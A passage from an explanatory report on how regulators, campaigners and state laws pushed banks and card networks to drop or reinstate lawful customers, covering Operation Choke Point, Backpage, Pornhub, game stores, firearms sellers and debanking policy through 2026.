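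That was hard to prove for lenders that were still in business. In February 2017, the judge refused to order an immediate halt to the alleged pressure, according to the law firm Orrick (2017). In a later opinion in *Advance America v. FDIC*, she explained that the lenders would probably not be able to show that they had lost the right to hold a bank account or been broadly excluded from their industry. In July she refused to end the case, although the agencies had shown that the lenders "continue to access the banking system and remain quite profitable", according to Banking and Finance Law Daily (2017).

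*Appendix Volume I* (Cooper, Thompson and colleagues, 2018), a court filing by the lenders' lawyers, reproduces testimony from Glenn Bassett, whose company NorthState cashed cheques and made payday loans. Bassett described refusals by nine banks and credit unions, none of which, he said, named a regulator. An executive at one cited the scrutiny his bank faced over payday clients and suggested that Bassett look for an account offshore. NorthState eventually ran its payday business through an investment account at a brokerage, at extra cost.

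Regulators may have played a part despite the banks' silence. Branch staff may not have known why their bank had a policy, and the Chicago bank's dispute with its supervisors had taken place in private letters and calls. But the testimony doesn't show that all nine had come under pressure, since a bank may simply dislike the business.

Unsealed emails show more clearly what officials intended. In one, an FDIC official recalled that "the Chairman was unhappy" when the agency had considered a bank's deposit relationship with a payday lender, according to the Heritage Foundation's summary, *Newly Unsealed Documents Show Top FDIC Officials Running Operation Choke Point*. Heritage is a conservative think tank that opposed the operation. In April 2013 Joel Sweet, the Justice Department lawyer who had first proposed Choke Point, sent several agencies "a simple and elegant idea" for protecting consumers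 from predatory payday lenders. It involved barring banks from originating debits.

The FDIC later hired the law firm Davis Polk to review the inspector general's work. Wainstein (2020), in *Review of the FDIC Supervisory Approach Toward Banks Servicing “High-Risk List” Merchants*, reported that the audit had missed relevant emails that appeared in the lawsuit. The auditors had used Outlook's ordinary search function to search parts of a collection of more than 423,000 emails. They had not tried to resolve the conflicting accounts of a regional director, who remembered an order to move banks out of payday business, and the official who denied giving it. They also could not search the FDIC's informal agreements with banks, the kind of document in which the committee's staff had found restrictions on gun sellers.

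Wainstein rejected the suggestion that banks had merely misunderstood the FDIC, because there was "actual evidence of discouragement". He did not conclude that the FDIC's leaders had ordered the discouragement, and said the record was too incomplete to show how often it had happened.

### Why banks dropped whole trades

A bank could decide to close an account by comparing the fees it brought in with the cost of defending it, so most closures did not need a confrontation like the one in Chicago.

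Suppose a payday lender's account earns a small bank $4,000 a year, and checking the lender's licences and complaints costs $1,500. The bank also sees a 1 per cent chance each year of an investigation that would cost $200,000 to answer, an expected cost of $2,000, so the account still makes $500. If a wave of subpoenas raises that chance to 2 per cent, the expected cost becomes $4,000 and the bank loses $1,500 a year by keeping an honest client. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a small change in perceived risk can lead a bank to drop a client without any order to close the account.

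The same calculation explains why a bank may drop a whole industry. Finding out which lenders are honest costs more than the bank earns from the honest ones. Refusing them all is cheaper, and it is easier to defend to an examiner than a list of exceptions.

The banks' letters fit this explanation. Bank of Hawaii blamed the "increasing business expenses" of serving payday lenders and similar firms, and Hancock Bank said it could not manage an account at the level of scrutiny its regulators required. BankUnited told a Miami gun seller that it had nothing against him personally and that the problem was his industry. A trade group for payday lenders and cheque cashers supplied the first two letters to Congress, so they are not a representative sample. The committee's claim that more than 80 banks had cut ties with payday lenders is also weak evidence, because it came from a newspaper article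 about the lenders' lawsuit and the committee's staff did not show that the FDIC had caused each closure.

Officials could raise these costs without prohibiting anything. In March 2014 an FDIC supervisor in the Atlanta region replied by email to a bank that was considering processing payments for an online payday lender. He warned of "close regulatory scrutiny" and in-depth reviews, and added that the bank's reputation could suffer even with proper controls. Six months earlier the FDIC had told banks that it neither prohibited nor discouraged such business if they managed the risks. The regional director did not contact the bank to correct the message until September 2014, after a request from Congress had brought the email to light.

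In a September 2013 status report, Justice Department officials called banks' withdrawal from internet payday lending "a significant accomplishment". They recognised that some legitimate lenders might lose their accounts, but left it to those lenders to convince the banks that their business was lawful. The department's ethics office later concluded that its lawyers had not meant to discourage lawful categories of business by attaching the FDIC guidance. However, officials did seek category-wide bans in settlements. An internal email from October 2013 described proposals with "specific bans" on doing business with certain trades, including payday lending and credit repair.

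The department therefore created much of the risk, FDIC supervisors sometimes applied pressure directly, and the banks closed the accounts. In the Cato Institute study's terms, many of these closures were governmental, though they looked operational to the customer. An AI vendor could face a similar calculation with a lawful trade, such as security testing, that brings in little revenue but is expensive to review.

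### How the operation ended

On 16 August 2017, under a new administration, Assistant Attorney General Stephen Boyd told Congress that all the bank investigations were over and that the operation "will not be undertaken again", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Justice Department Formally Ends ‘Operation Choke Point’* (2017). He called it a "misguided initiative" and promised not to discourage financial services for lawful industries, naming short-term lending and firearms, according to National Mortgage News' *Choke Point is officially over, Justice Department says*. The department still maintained that the operation had uncovered crimes, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Operation Choke Point Terminated* (2017).

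The lenders' lawsuit lasted almost two years longer. In May 2019 the plaintiffs dropped the OCC from it, and the OCC (2019) repeated that it had never taken part in the operation. The FDIC settled on 22 May. Its *Statement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*, published with the settlement letter, set out the agency's rules on account closures and promised more training for examiners. In the letter, the FDIC acknowledged that "certain employees" had acted against its policy on payday lenders and that this had "created misperceptions". The letter did not mention any payment to the lenders. Advance America's chief legal officer said the lawsuit had uncovered a campaign driven by "personal scorn for our industry", according to American Banker's *FDIC, payday lenders agree to settle Choke Point lawsuit*.

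The FDIC had adopted its main safeguard in January 2015. Examiners who want a bank to close a deposit account must put the recommendation in writing, give a supervisory reason beyond reputation risk and get the regional director's approval. Regional directors report these cases to the FDIC's board every quarter, and had reported none by the time of the settlement. Examiners may have stopped asking banks to close accounts, but any requests made in unrecorded phone calls would not appear in these reports. The reporting rule covers deposit accounts, whereas the Chicago dispute concerned payment processing.

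## How did card networks come to set rules for adult sites?

In the summer of 2015, Visa and Mastercard both dropped a website within two days of a letter from Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois. The officials behind Operation Choke Point could supervise or subpoena banks, but Dart had no authority over either card network.

### A sheriff's letter about Backpage

Backpage was a classified-ads site with eleven kinds of ad, including rentals and jobs. Its adult section carried ads for escorts, strippers and phone sex, and Dart believed that it helped traffickers sell women and children. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost in 2009, because US law generally doesn't treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. This time he went to the payment companies.

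On 29 June 2015, Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to the networks on official stationery, telling them to "cease and desist" from letting cardholders buy ads on sites like Backpage. He cited the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name, within a week, an employee he could work with. The next day his communications director emailed Visa about a press conference planned for the following morning, and said its tone would "change considerably" if Visa cut ties that night. One Visa employee wrote to another that such messages "could easily be taken for blackmail". Mastercard stopped the payments at once and Visa followed. Both blocked payments for every ad on the site, including ads for rentals.

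Backpage made its adult ads free and sued Sheriff Dart. The trial judge refused an injunction, reasoning that the networks might have acted for their own business reasons. Visa had sworn that it never felt threatened. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 2015. In *Backpage.com, LLC v. Thomas J. Dart*, Posner (2015) wrote for the court that Dart had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech against the government. He wrote that a sheriff may denounce a website but may not threaten its suppliers with legal sanctions to silence it.

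Posner concluded that the threat had caused the cut-off because private citizens had complained to the networks before without effect, and the networks had known for years what Backpage advertised. He gave Visa's denial little weight because he thought an executive could be expected to say that. If courts accepted such denials, an official could threaten a company while condemning its customer, and the company would claim that it had acted on principle. By that reasoning, Visa's denial of government pressure over WikiLeaks is also weak evidence, though nobody has produced a comparable letter or email in that case.

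Posner also explained that two global companies gave in to a county sheriff because Backpage was worth little to them. Backpage's revenue in 2014 was $135 million, and the networks earned only a small fraction of that, compared with their combined revenue of more than $22 billion. A lawsuit or a week of bad press could easily cost them more than they earned from Backpage.

The court barred Dart from threatening payment companies and made him send them a copy of its order, but it did not require Visa or Mastercard to take Backpage back. Backpage was also not a clear case of a lawful customer. In 2018 federal authorities seized the site, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution. In 2024 the Supreme Court relied on the same distinction between persuasion and coercion in *NRA v. Vullo*, a case about a regulator and insurers.

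### Pornhub in December 2020

The pressure over Pornhub came from a New York Times column by Nicholas Kristof, published on 4 December 2020, about videos of rape and child sexual abuse on the site. Pornhub's owner was MindGeek, a Montreal company since renamed Aylo.

Until that month, anyone could upload a video to Pornhub without proving who they were. *He used Pornhub as the gun* (Kenner, 2026), an investigation for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes a woman whose former boyfriend had coerced her into making sexual videos. From September 2019 he posted videos and photographs of her more than 100 times, through accounts in her name that gave her address and employer. Users uploaded more than 6.8 million videos to the site in 2019. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that MindGeek did not review videos reported as abusive until they had at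 least 16 reports.

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, had met Visa and Mastercard earlier in 2020 and asked them to stop serving Pornhub. The networks did so only after the column. Fortune's *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020) reports that on 10 December Mastercard ended the use of its cards on the site, saying its own investigation had confirmed unlawful content, and that Visa suspended payments before finishing its inquiry. Pornhub also removed at least 10 million videos, The Logic reported.

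Pornhub announced its ban on uploads by unverified users two days before the networks withdrew, so the withdrawal itself cannot have caused the ban, though the threat of it probably helped. The FTC and the state of Utah alleged that MindGeek began auditing its sites for abuse only in 2020, when card processors threatened fines or a cut-off and the press started reporting on the problem. Those audits found tens of thousands of videos of child abuse or of people who had not consented. In the FTC's September 2025 case against the company, one commissioner credited the column and then the card companies' pressure, which he called "a direct threat to Aylo's business model" (Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*).

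The FTC and Utah took much longer, settling with Aylo almost five years after the networks had acted. Aylo agreed to pay Utah $5 million and to verify that everyone shown on its sites was an adult who had consented. The victims got no money from the settlement because, as Meador explained, the Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the law the FTC used does not allow it.

Pressure over card payments also had limits. According to the FTC, when a processor threatened a fine over a channel called "PunishTeens", MindGeek removed the channel from both the free and paid versions of Pornhub but left the same videos on its other sites.

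The clean-up also hurt performers who had done nothing wrong. Pornhub called the networks' decision "crushing" for hundreds of thousands of models. The company was defending its own revenue, but Amber Haze, a sex worker who disagreed with many of its practices, told The Logic that she had to use the site because the viewers were there. Kenner reports that, according to the complaint by the FTC and Utah, the company removed more than 347,000 videos as non-consensual in 2020. That is about 3 per cent of the 10 million that Pornhub pulled, although the two counts may not cover the same videos. The site could not tell how many of the others were abusive, because it had never asked who uploaded or appeared in them.

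### Mastercard's rules for the whole trade

In April 2021 Mastercard turned the demands made of one company into rules for every online seller of pornography. It announced them in Verdeschi (2021), in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, and they took effect that October. An acquirer must certify that an adult site has controls to "monitor, block and, where necessary, take down all illegal content". The announcement lists four further requirements:

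- The site must document the age and identity of "all people depicted and those uploading the content".
- It must review content "prior to publication".
- It must resolve complaints about illegal or non-consensual content "within seven business days".
- Anyone depicted must be able to appeal to have the content removed.

The rules also cover how sites advertise and what they report to their acquirers, according to The Paypers, a payments news site.

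Each requirement addresses a failure at Pornhub. The boyfriend in Kenner's account could not have opened accounts in his victim's name on a site that checked identities properly, and the seven-day deadline is much stricter than Pornhub's practice of waiting for a sixteenth report. The rules also changed what a card network does. Rule 5.12.7 lets Mastercard decide what merchants may not sell, but the 2021 rules, which no legislature voted on, tell a lawful industry how to check its suppliers, edit its content and handle its complaints.

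Organisations that support sex workers objected to the rules in a complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2023). One reason for their concern is that the announcement of the rules gives an appeal to a person who wants a video taken down, but not to a performer whose lawful video the site rejects. A site risks its card payments by publishing the wrong video and loses little by refusing a good one, so its reviewers have reason to refuse anything doubtful.

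Identity checks can also endanger performers, who often work under false names for their own safety and would be exposed by a leak. The FTC alleged that after Pornhub began verifying performers through an outside company, Aylo kept their identity data indefinitely, without encrypting it or putting it behind a firewall, despite having told them they could trust that it was secure.

### The lawsuit against Visa

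Serena Fleites, whose story Kristof told in his column, sued MindGeek and Visa in June 2021. She says her boyfriend coerced her into sending him nude videos when she was 14, then uploaded them to Pornhub. US trafficking law allows victims to sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a trafficking venture, or who conspires to do so. Her lawyers argue that Visa is liable because it continued to process MindGeek's payments.

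In July 2022 the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to release Visa from the case (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Visa's Motion to Dismiss*, 2022). Within a week Visa suspended card payments to TrafficJunky, MindGeek's advertising arm. Visa's chief executive said he disagreed with the ruling but that it had "created new uncertainty" about TrafficJunky's role, according to The Washington Times (2022). Mastercard also suspended TrafficJunky. The court had found nothing proven against Visa, but the prospect of a trial was enough to deprive MindGeek's advertisers of their usual way of paying.

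In September 2025 a new judge, Wesley Hsu, dismissed every claim against Visa, according to the law firm Buchalter (2025). The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint, and on 9 July 2026 Hsu allowed two claims to go ahead, one for conspiracy under the trafficking law and one under California's unfair competition law. He permanently dismissed a separate civil conspiracy claim, according to Payments Dive, a trade publication. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported that the new complaint had strengthened the allegation that Visa gave Pornhub preferential treatment despite knowing about illegal content. The judge referred to an alleged agreement that "minimizes the visibility of illegal conduct", according to McGrady (2026) in the adult-industry publication AVN.

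At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Hsu has not found that Visa knew or agreed to anything. Visa also faces 14 related cases. On 22 July Hsu refused Visa's request to penalise the plaintiffs' lawyers for allegations it called baseless.

Two days earlier, the judge had dismissed the same trafficking claims against a group of hedge funds that once lent MindGeek money. He explained in *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that conspiracy requires actual knowledge of the unlawful purpose, and that the plaintiffs had not identified any report or message that would have given the lenders that knowledge. The two rulings give payment companies a reason not to investigate their clients, because a network that finds abuse and keeps the client is in more legal danger than one that never looks, although dropping the client is safest of all.

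In Backpage's case, Posner described card companies as remote intermediaries whom prosecutors were unlikely to pursue. Visa has since spent five years defending itself against claims by victims of a merchant it served. MindGeek's successor has agreed to pay $120 million to settle class claims by survivors of child abuse in California and Alabama, and a judge gave the deal preliminary approval in November 2026, according to Law360's *Pornhub Gets Initial Nod For $120M Child Content Class Deal*.

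### OnlyFans and its banks

OnlyFans is a subscription site where performers sell videos and pictures to their followers. By 2021 it had about two million creators, many of them sex workers. On 19 August that year it announced that it would ban sexually explicit content from 1 October, though it would still allow some nudity. It said it was complying with requests from its banks and payout providers. Six days later it dropped the plan, saying it had obtained the assurances it needed but not from whom.

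Tim Stokely, OnlyFans's founder and chief executive, told the Financial Times that three banks were behind the site's planned ban on sexually explicit content. He said BNY Mellon had been rejecting transfers connected with the company, Metro Bank had closed its account at short notice in 2019, and JPMorgan Chase was closing the accounts of sex workers. Mastercard's new rules, due to start in October, had seemed the obvious cause, but Stokely said OnlyFans already complied with them and that they had played no part.

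Stokely's explanation makes sense because a site like OnlyFans needs two payment systems. It collects subscribers' money through cards and pays creators by ordinary bank transfer. A bank that handles the transfers can stop the business even if Visa and Mastercard are satisfied with it, and card network rules don't govern when the bank may do so. But Stokely had a strong incentive to direct his creators' anger elsewhere, and the banks did not publicly confirm his account.

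The creators kept their income, but for six days they believed they would lose it. The only explanation came from a company that said the decision was not really its own.

### Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, published an open letter to the heads of payment companies including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. It asked them to stop processing payments for Steam and itch.io, two online game shops that it said sold games depicting rape, incest and child abuse. Steam, owned by the US company Valve, is the largest shop for computer games, and itch.io is a small marketplace popular with independent developers.

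Within days Valve had banned games that might break the standards of its payment processors or of the card networks and banks behind them. It removed many titles, a large number of them with incest themes. On 24 July itch.io, without warning the makers, hid all its adult games from its search and browsing pages while it reviewed them. These included lawful work that Collective Shout had not complained about. A week later itch.io began to list free adult games again, but not paid ones.

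Mastercard said on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on any game platform, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had not talked to it directly, although Valve had asked it to. According to Valve, Mastercard had spoken to payment processors and acquirers, and the processors had then spoken to Valve. Valve said the processors rejected its policy of selling games that were legal to distribute, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand. itch.io said Stripe had told it that Stripe's banking partners would not permit sexually explicit content, even though the card networks generally did.

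Mastercard's and Valve's accounts of their dispute could both be true. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) describes the programme that enforces Rule 5.12.7. A case can begin with a referral from the police or an industry group, or with a complaint from "other stakeholders", which could include a campaign group. Mastercard then writes to the acquirer, which normally has five business days to send a plan to fix the problem, along with the merchant's contract and sales figures. The merchant takes part only if its acquirer involves it.

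Mastercard may reduce the $200,000 charge if the acquirer gets the offending sales stopped within two business days. The discount can be 75 per cent, leaving $50,000 to pay, if the acquirer uses an approved monitoring company, or 25 per cent, leaving $150,000, if it does not. These discounts are not available after two days. An acquirer that finds and stops the sales before Mastercard notices them may pay nothing.

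An acquirer therefore has good reason to act on its own guess about what Mastercard would object to, before Mastercard has made a decision. A shop with thousands of adult games can't review them all in two days, but it can hide the whole category in an afternoon. There is no public evidence that Mastercard opened a formal case over Steam or itch.io, but acquirers have this incentive either way.

The claim that Mastercard allows all lawful purchases is harder to defend, because Rule 5.12.7 separately bans sales that may damage Mastercard's reputation. That ban would be unnecessary if Mastercard allowed every lawful sale.

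Collective Shout had a serious argument, since some of these games invited players to act out sexual violence, and some countries ban material that others allow. But the strongest justification for the 2021 rules was that a video on Pornhub might record a real assault on a person who needs it taken down. That does not apply to the games, because drawn characters cannot be filmed without their consent. The case against the games has to rest on their effect on players or on the offence they cause. Legislatures disagree on those questions, and card companies have no special knowledge of them.

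Developers who lost sales had nobody to argue with. Valve pointed to its processors, the processors cited Mastercard's rule, and Mastercard said shops had a duty to keep out unlawful content. In itch.io's case, Stripe pointed to its banks, which it had not named. Mastercard's rules still contained the reputation clause in June 2026. By then, card companies had also put pressure on AI image services.

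## What happened when banks and card networks acted on firearms sellers?

Payment companies clashed with campaigners, performers and game developers over adult sites. When financial companies acted on firearms, they also clashed with state governments.

In the spring of 2018, two banks set conditions for their gun industry clients, and a New York regulator pressed banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. Four years later, an international standards body created a code that identifies gun shops in card payments. The code prompted more state laws than the banks' conditions did, although it did not cut anyone off from card payments.

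### Conditions at Citigroup and Bank of America

In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Five weeks later Citigroup announced conditions for shops that borrowed from it or offered its credit cards. According to *Announcing Our U.S. Commercial Firearms Policy* (Skyler, 2018), these shops could not sell a gun to anyone who had not passed a background check, had to place restrictions on sales to people under 21, and could not sell bump stocks (devices that make a semi-automatic rifle fire faster) or high-capacity magazines. If clients declined these conditions, Citigroup would help them move their business elsewhere.

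Each condition was stricter than federal law. At the time, a licensed dealer could sell a rifle to an 18-year-old, stock all of these accessories, and complete a sale if the background check was still unresolved after three business days. A gun shop could therefore obey the law and still lose its bank. But Citigroup's cardholders could still use their cards to buy guns wherever they liked.

In April Bank of America said it would stop lending to companies that made military-style guns for civilians. It had only a handful of such clients, and its vice-chairman, Anne Finucane, did not expect much to change. "We're not solving the problem," she told a conference (Fry, 2018, in Fortune). The bank also moved slowly. According to a letter from Democratic members of Congress, published by Rep. Casten's office (2024), it contributed $43 million to a loan package for the gunmaker Remington before ending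 the relationship.

The banks seem to have chosen these two policies themselves, although the FDIC had put firearms on its 2011 list of high-risk merchants. Bank of America's chief executive told shareholders that more than 150 employees had recently lost a relative in a shooting.

### NRA v. Vullo

Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. In 2017 the department began investigating insurance that companies sold through the NRA to its members. Some of the policies covered intentional shootings, and New York law does not allow such coverage, so the investigation had a proper purpose.

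The NRA alleged in its complaint that Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London and told them her department would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April 2018 she sent insurers and banks letters urging them to consider the reputation risk of dealing with the NRA. Both banks had already announced their gun policies, so the letters cannot have prompted them. Lloyd's told its underwriters to end all NRA-related insurance and not to offer any in future, according to Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *Gun-speech case fails on qualified immunity* (2025).

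On 30 May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use the state's power to punish or suppress its speech. To separate persuasion from coercion, courts ask four questions, which the Congressional Research Service traces to earlier rulings by lower courts:

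- What words and tone did the official use?
- Did the official have regulatory authority over the company?
- Did the company take the message as a threat?
- Did the official refer to adverse consequences?

No single answer settles a case. Justice Neil Gorsuch called the questions mere "guideposts", SCOTUSblog reported, and said that what matters is whether the conduct as a whole could reasonably be understood as a threat meant to punish speech. Sotomayor did give weight to an official's authority, writing that the greater and more direct it is, "the less likely a person will feel free to disregard a directive", according to the ABA Journal.

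The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* explains that the appeals court erred by judging each allegation on its own. Read alone, Vullo's letters looked like ordinary advice about managing risk, but an insurer that was already under investigation and had heard about the Lloyd's meeting could read them differently.

The same questions help in judging the earlier disputes. Senator Lieberman had no regulatory power over the companies he asked to drop WikiLeaks, so his appeal is easier to defend as persuasion. Sheriff Dart had no such power over Visa either, but he cited the money-laundering law and set a deadline.

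The NRA lost its lawsuit despite winning the legal argument at the Supreme Court. The Court had left open whether Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. On 17 July 2025 the Second Circuit held that she did (*NRA v. Vullo Opinion*, 2025). It reasoned that no precedent in 2018 clearly barred a regulator from pressuring other companies over "nonexpressive conduct", in this case selling insurance, and it told the trial court to dismiss the remaining claims. The Supreme Court refused to hear a second appeal on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

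No trial tested whether Vullo said what the NRA alleged. The 2024 ruling should make it harder for a regulator who does the same now to claim the law was unclear. Qualified immunity also does not prevent a court from ordering an official to stop such pressure, which is the remedy Backpage obtained against Dart. But a customer can use that remedy only if it discovers the pressure while it is still going on.

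### Texas excludes the banks

Texas used its own borrowing to punish banks for their gun policies. Senate Bill 19, which took effect on 1 September 2021, required a company seeking a government contract to verify in writing that it had no policy that "discriminates against a firearm entity or firearm trade association". A companion law, Senate Bill 13, required companies to verify that they did not boycott the fossil fuel industry.

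These laws mattered to banks because cities and school districts borrow by selling bonds, usually to an underwriter, a bank that resells them to investors. Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Fidelity stopped bidding for Texas bonds when the laws took effect. Together they had been underwriting about 35 per cent of the state's municipal debt.

The economists Garrett and Ivanov (2023), in *Gas, Guns, and Governments*, estimated what the five banks' departure cost Texas borrowers. The laws applied statewide, but they affected some borrowers more than others because cities and school districts tend to return to the same underwriters. Between 2007 and 2016, Mesquite's school district used none of the five banks, while Pflugerville's sold about 70 per cent of its bonds through them. Garrett and Ivanov compared the interest rates paid by borrowers like Pflugerville with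 those paid by borrowers like Mesquite, before and after September 2021. They made the same comparison in other states, where the five banks still operated, to remove the effect of anything that had affected such borrowers nationwide.

After the laws took effect, borrowers that had relied on the five banks for more than half of their bonds paid interest rates 0.30 to 0.41 percentage points higher than other borrowers, when the average rate in Texas was about 2 per cent. Fewer banks bid at their auctions, and the bids varied more. Many of these borrowers stopped holding auctions and negotiated a price with one underwriter instead. Rates for the two groups had moved closely together for nearly five years before the laws, which makes it more likely that the laws caused the gap.

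The increase averaged about 0.144 percentage points over all the money borrowed. Texas borrowers issued $31.8 billion of bonds in the first eight months. If the bonds stay outstanding until they mature, an average of 11 years, the extra interest is $31.8 billion × 0.00144 × 11, or about $504 million. If the borrowers repay at the first opportunity, the average falls to 6.2 years and the cost to $284 million.

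These totals are projections of interest over the life of the bonds, and the study covers only eight months. It stops in April 2022, when Citigroup returned to underwrite a $1.2 billion airport deal. JPMorgan filed a letter of compliance the next month. In a summary for Brookings' *Gas, guns, and governments*, Garrett and Ivanov write that they could not establish whether Texas or the banks had changed their behaviour, so nobody knows whether the higher rates would have lasted. Because the two laws took effect on the same day, the study can't separate the gun law's effect from the energy law's. It also didn't measure whether any gun company found it easier to borrow, which was presumably the point of the gun law.

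Garrett and Ivanov estimate that the five banks gave up between $54 million in revenue and $95 million in profit over the same eight months. The lowest estimate of the cost to Texas borrowers is about three times the highest estimate of the cost to the banks.

In February 2026 Judge Alan Albright struck down the energy law, Senate Bill 13, because it violated the First Amendment by penalising companies for "all manner of protected expression concerning fossil fuels", and because it was too vague, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas’ Fossil Fuel Investment Boycott Ban Struck Down by Judge* (2026). An appeals court then suspended his ruling, and by June Texas was enforcing the law again, as Pierog (2026) reported in *Texas resumes enforcing fossil fuel 'boycotter' law after appeals court action*. A similar First Amendment argument might apply to the gun law. A bank could argue that if New York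 may not use its power over insurers to punish the NRA's advocacy, Texas may not use state contracts to punish the bank's views on guns. The difficulty for the bank would be showing that its lending policy expresses a view and is not simply a way of doing business.

### How the banks retreated

Garrett and Ivanov concluded in 2022 that the banks had preferred to leave Texas rather than give up their policies, but that did not last. Citigroup had tried to keep both its Texas business and its gun policy by filing a letter that certified its compliance. The gun industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), objected. In January 2023 the state attorney general's office found that the bank "discriminates" against the firearms industry and rejected the letter, according to Fortune (2023). Citigroup had ranked fourth among lead underwriters of Texas bonds the year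 before, according to The Bond Buyer's *Citigroup ousted as muni underwriter in Texas*.

Bank of America was the next to relax its policy. In October 2023 the attorney general warned public bodies to look closely at companies' written verifications, and cited the bank's approach to gun companies. In November the bank assured members of Congress that it was still following its 2018 policy. In December it replaced the ban with a review by a senior risk committee. Democrats who wrote to complain blamed pressure from Texas and from Florida, which had passed a similar law. Although they opposed the change, the timing supports their explanation.

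Citigroup dropped its gun policy on 3 June 2025. In *Reinforcing our Commitment to Fair Access to Financial Services*, Skyler (2025) gave as reasons concerns about fair access to banking and recent executive orders, which were part of a wider federal campaign against debanking. He described the old policy as "prudent risk management", although the 2018 announcement did not mention risk and presented the policy as the company doing its part against gun violence. He also said that many retailers had been following the recommended practices, but gave no evidence that the bank's conditions were the reason.

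The NSSF (2025) welcomed the decision. March For Our Lives (2025), a gun-control group founded by survivors of the Parkland shooting, accused the bank of caving to the Trump administration. Officials pushed banks to drop lawful customers during Operation Choke Point and to take lawful customers back in this case, and both times the banks changed their policies in response.

### A code for gun shops

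Until 2022, card payments to a gun shop usually carried the code for sporting goods or general merchandise. On 9 September that year, the International Organization for Standardization approved a separate merchant category code, 5723, for gun and ammunition shops. Gun-control advocates hoped that banks could use it to spot suspicious purchases.

The code is a poor tool for that, as Visa pointed out within days. It identifies the shop but not the goods, so a rifle and a pair of hunting boots look the same. In *Protecting legal commerce* (2022), Visa said it would adopt the code like any other but that private companies should not "serve as moral arbiters". That position is hard to reconcile with Visa's treatment of WikiLeaks.

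The gun industry had reason to worry about a separate merchant code for gun shops, even though the code itself would not block any sales. Lawrence Keane of the NSSF called it "a first step" towards restricting lawful sales, according to Fortune (2024). The code would let card networks set extra requirements for gun shops as a group, which they cannot do while those shops share a code with other sporting goods sellers.

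State legislators began to propose bans on the code within months. On 9 March 2023 Visa paused work on it, citing "significant confusion and legal uncertainty" caused by the state bills, and Mastercard paused too. The legislation continued, and Payments Dive reported later that year that Texas, Florida, Montana and several other states had acted against the code. The Montana Legislature's *Firearms code* forbids financial institutions, including card networks, from requiring gun shops to use a different code from general or sporting goods retailers. Texas gave its attorney general power to investigate. West Virginia lets shops and customers sue for damages, according to NRA-ILA (2023), the NRA's lobbying arm.

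California instead required the networks to make the code available. ABC News' *Should gun store sales get special credit card tracking?* reported that the law took effect on 1 July 2024, as bans came into force in Georgia, Iowa, Tennessee and Wyoming. Colorado and New York also require the code. The Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation's *Merchant Category Codes & Firearm Purchases* counts twenty states that prohibit it.

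A network would therefore break the law in up to twenty states by applying the code nationwide, or in three by not applying it at all. Doing nothing was no longer safe because California's legislators acted after the networks had paused. The industry settled on a practice that varies by state. Bank of America's *MCC 5723 Guns and Ammunition* (2025) limits the code to merchants in states that require it, so gun shops in the 27 states without a law of either kind keep their old codes.

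The conflict over lending was more one-sided. Texas and Florida passed laws against conditions like Citigroup's, while members of Congress who supported the banks' policies wrote letters. A bank could satisfy both states by dropping its conditions, and the two banks eventually moved toward doing so.

Card companies could follow different practices in different states because a category code is assigned to a shop, which has an address. An AI vendor that restricted work for gun sellers would find this harder if states passed opposing laws, because a single account may serve a company's staff and customers in all fifty states.

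## How did law and public opinion respond to the refusals?

Texas's bond law was part of a wider reaction against financial companies that refused lawful customers. Since 2021, US officials and legislators have tried to stop regulators from pushing banks to drop customers, and to stop banks and card networks from refusing lawful customers even on their own initiative. The choice between these two remedies depends on who causes the refusals and how often the reason is political, and both are still disputed.

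### The fair access rule of January 2021

In the last days of Donald Trump's first presidency, the OCC finalised a "fair access" rule for banks. It would have made them judge each customer on measurable risks instead of turning away whole categories, such as gunmakers, payday lenders, coal mines, adult entertainment and crypto firms. A bank that refused every payday lender because its directors disliked the business would have broken the rule, whether or not a regulator had pressed it to refuse them.

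The rule would also have made banks pay for checking each client, the cost that had led many of them to drop whole trades.

The OCC halted the rule before it took effect, soon after Joe Biden took office. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Federal and State Efforts Intensify Focus on Debanking* (2026), the agency said banks were still subject to its existing guidance, which advised them to weigh each customer's risk before cutting off a whole category. Such guidance sets out what supervisors expect of banks, but a refused customer cannot enforce it.

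### Executive Order 14331

On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans". The order did not bind banks directly, but it instructed bank regulators to stop using reputation risk. It also instructed them and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which handles consumers' complaints about financial companies, to investigate the banks.

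According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Trump Administration's Debanking Initiative* (2025), the agencies had until 5 December 2025 to identify any past or current policy that could have led to debanking, and then had to take remedial action, which could include fines. They had until 3 February 2026 to search their complaint data for banks that had refused customers because of religion. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits religious discrimination in lending but doesn't mention politics.

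The order therefore restrained regulators from then on and directed them to review decisions that some banks had made under their pressure.

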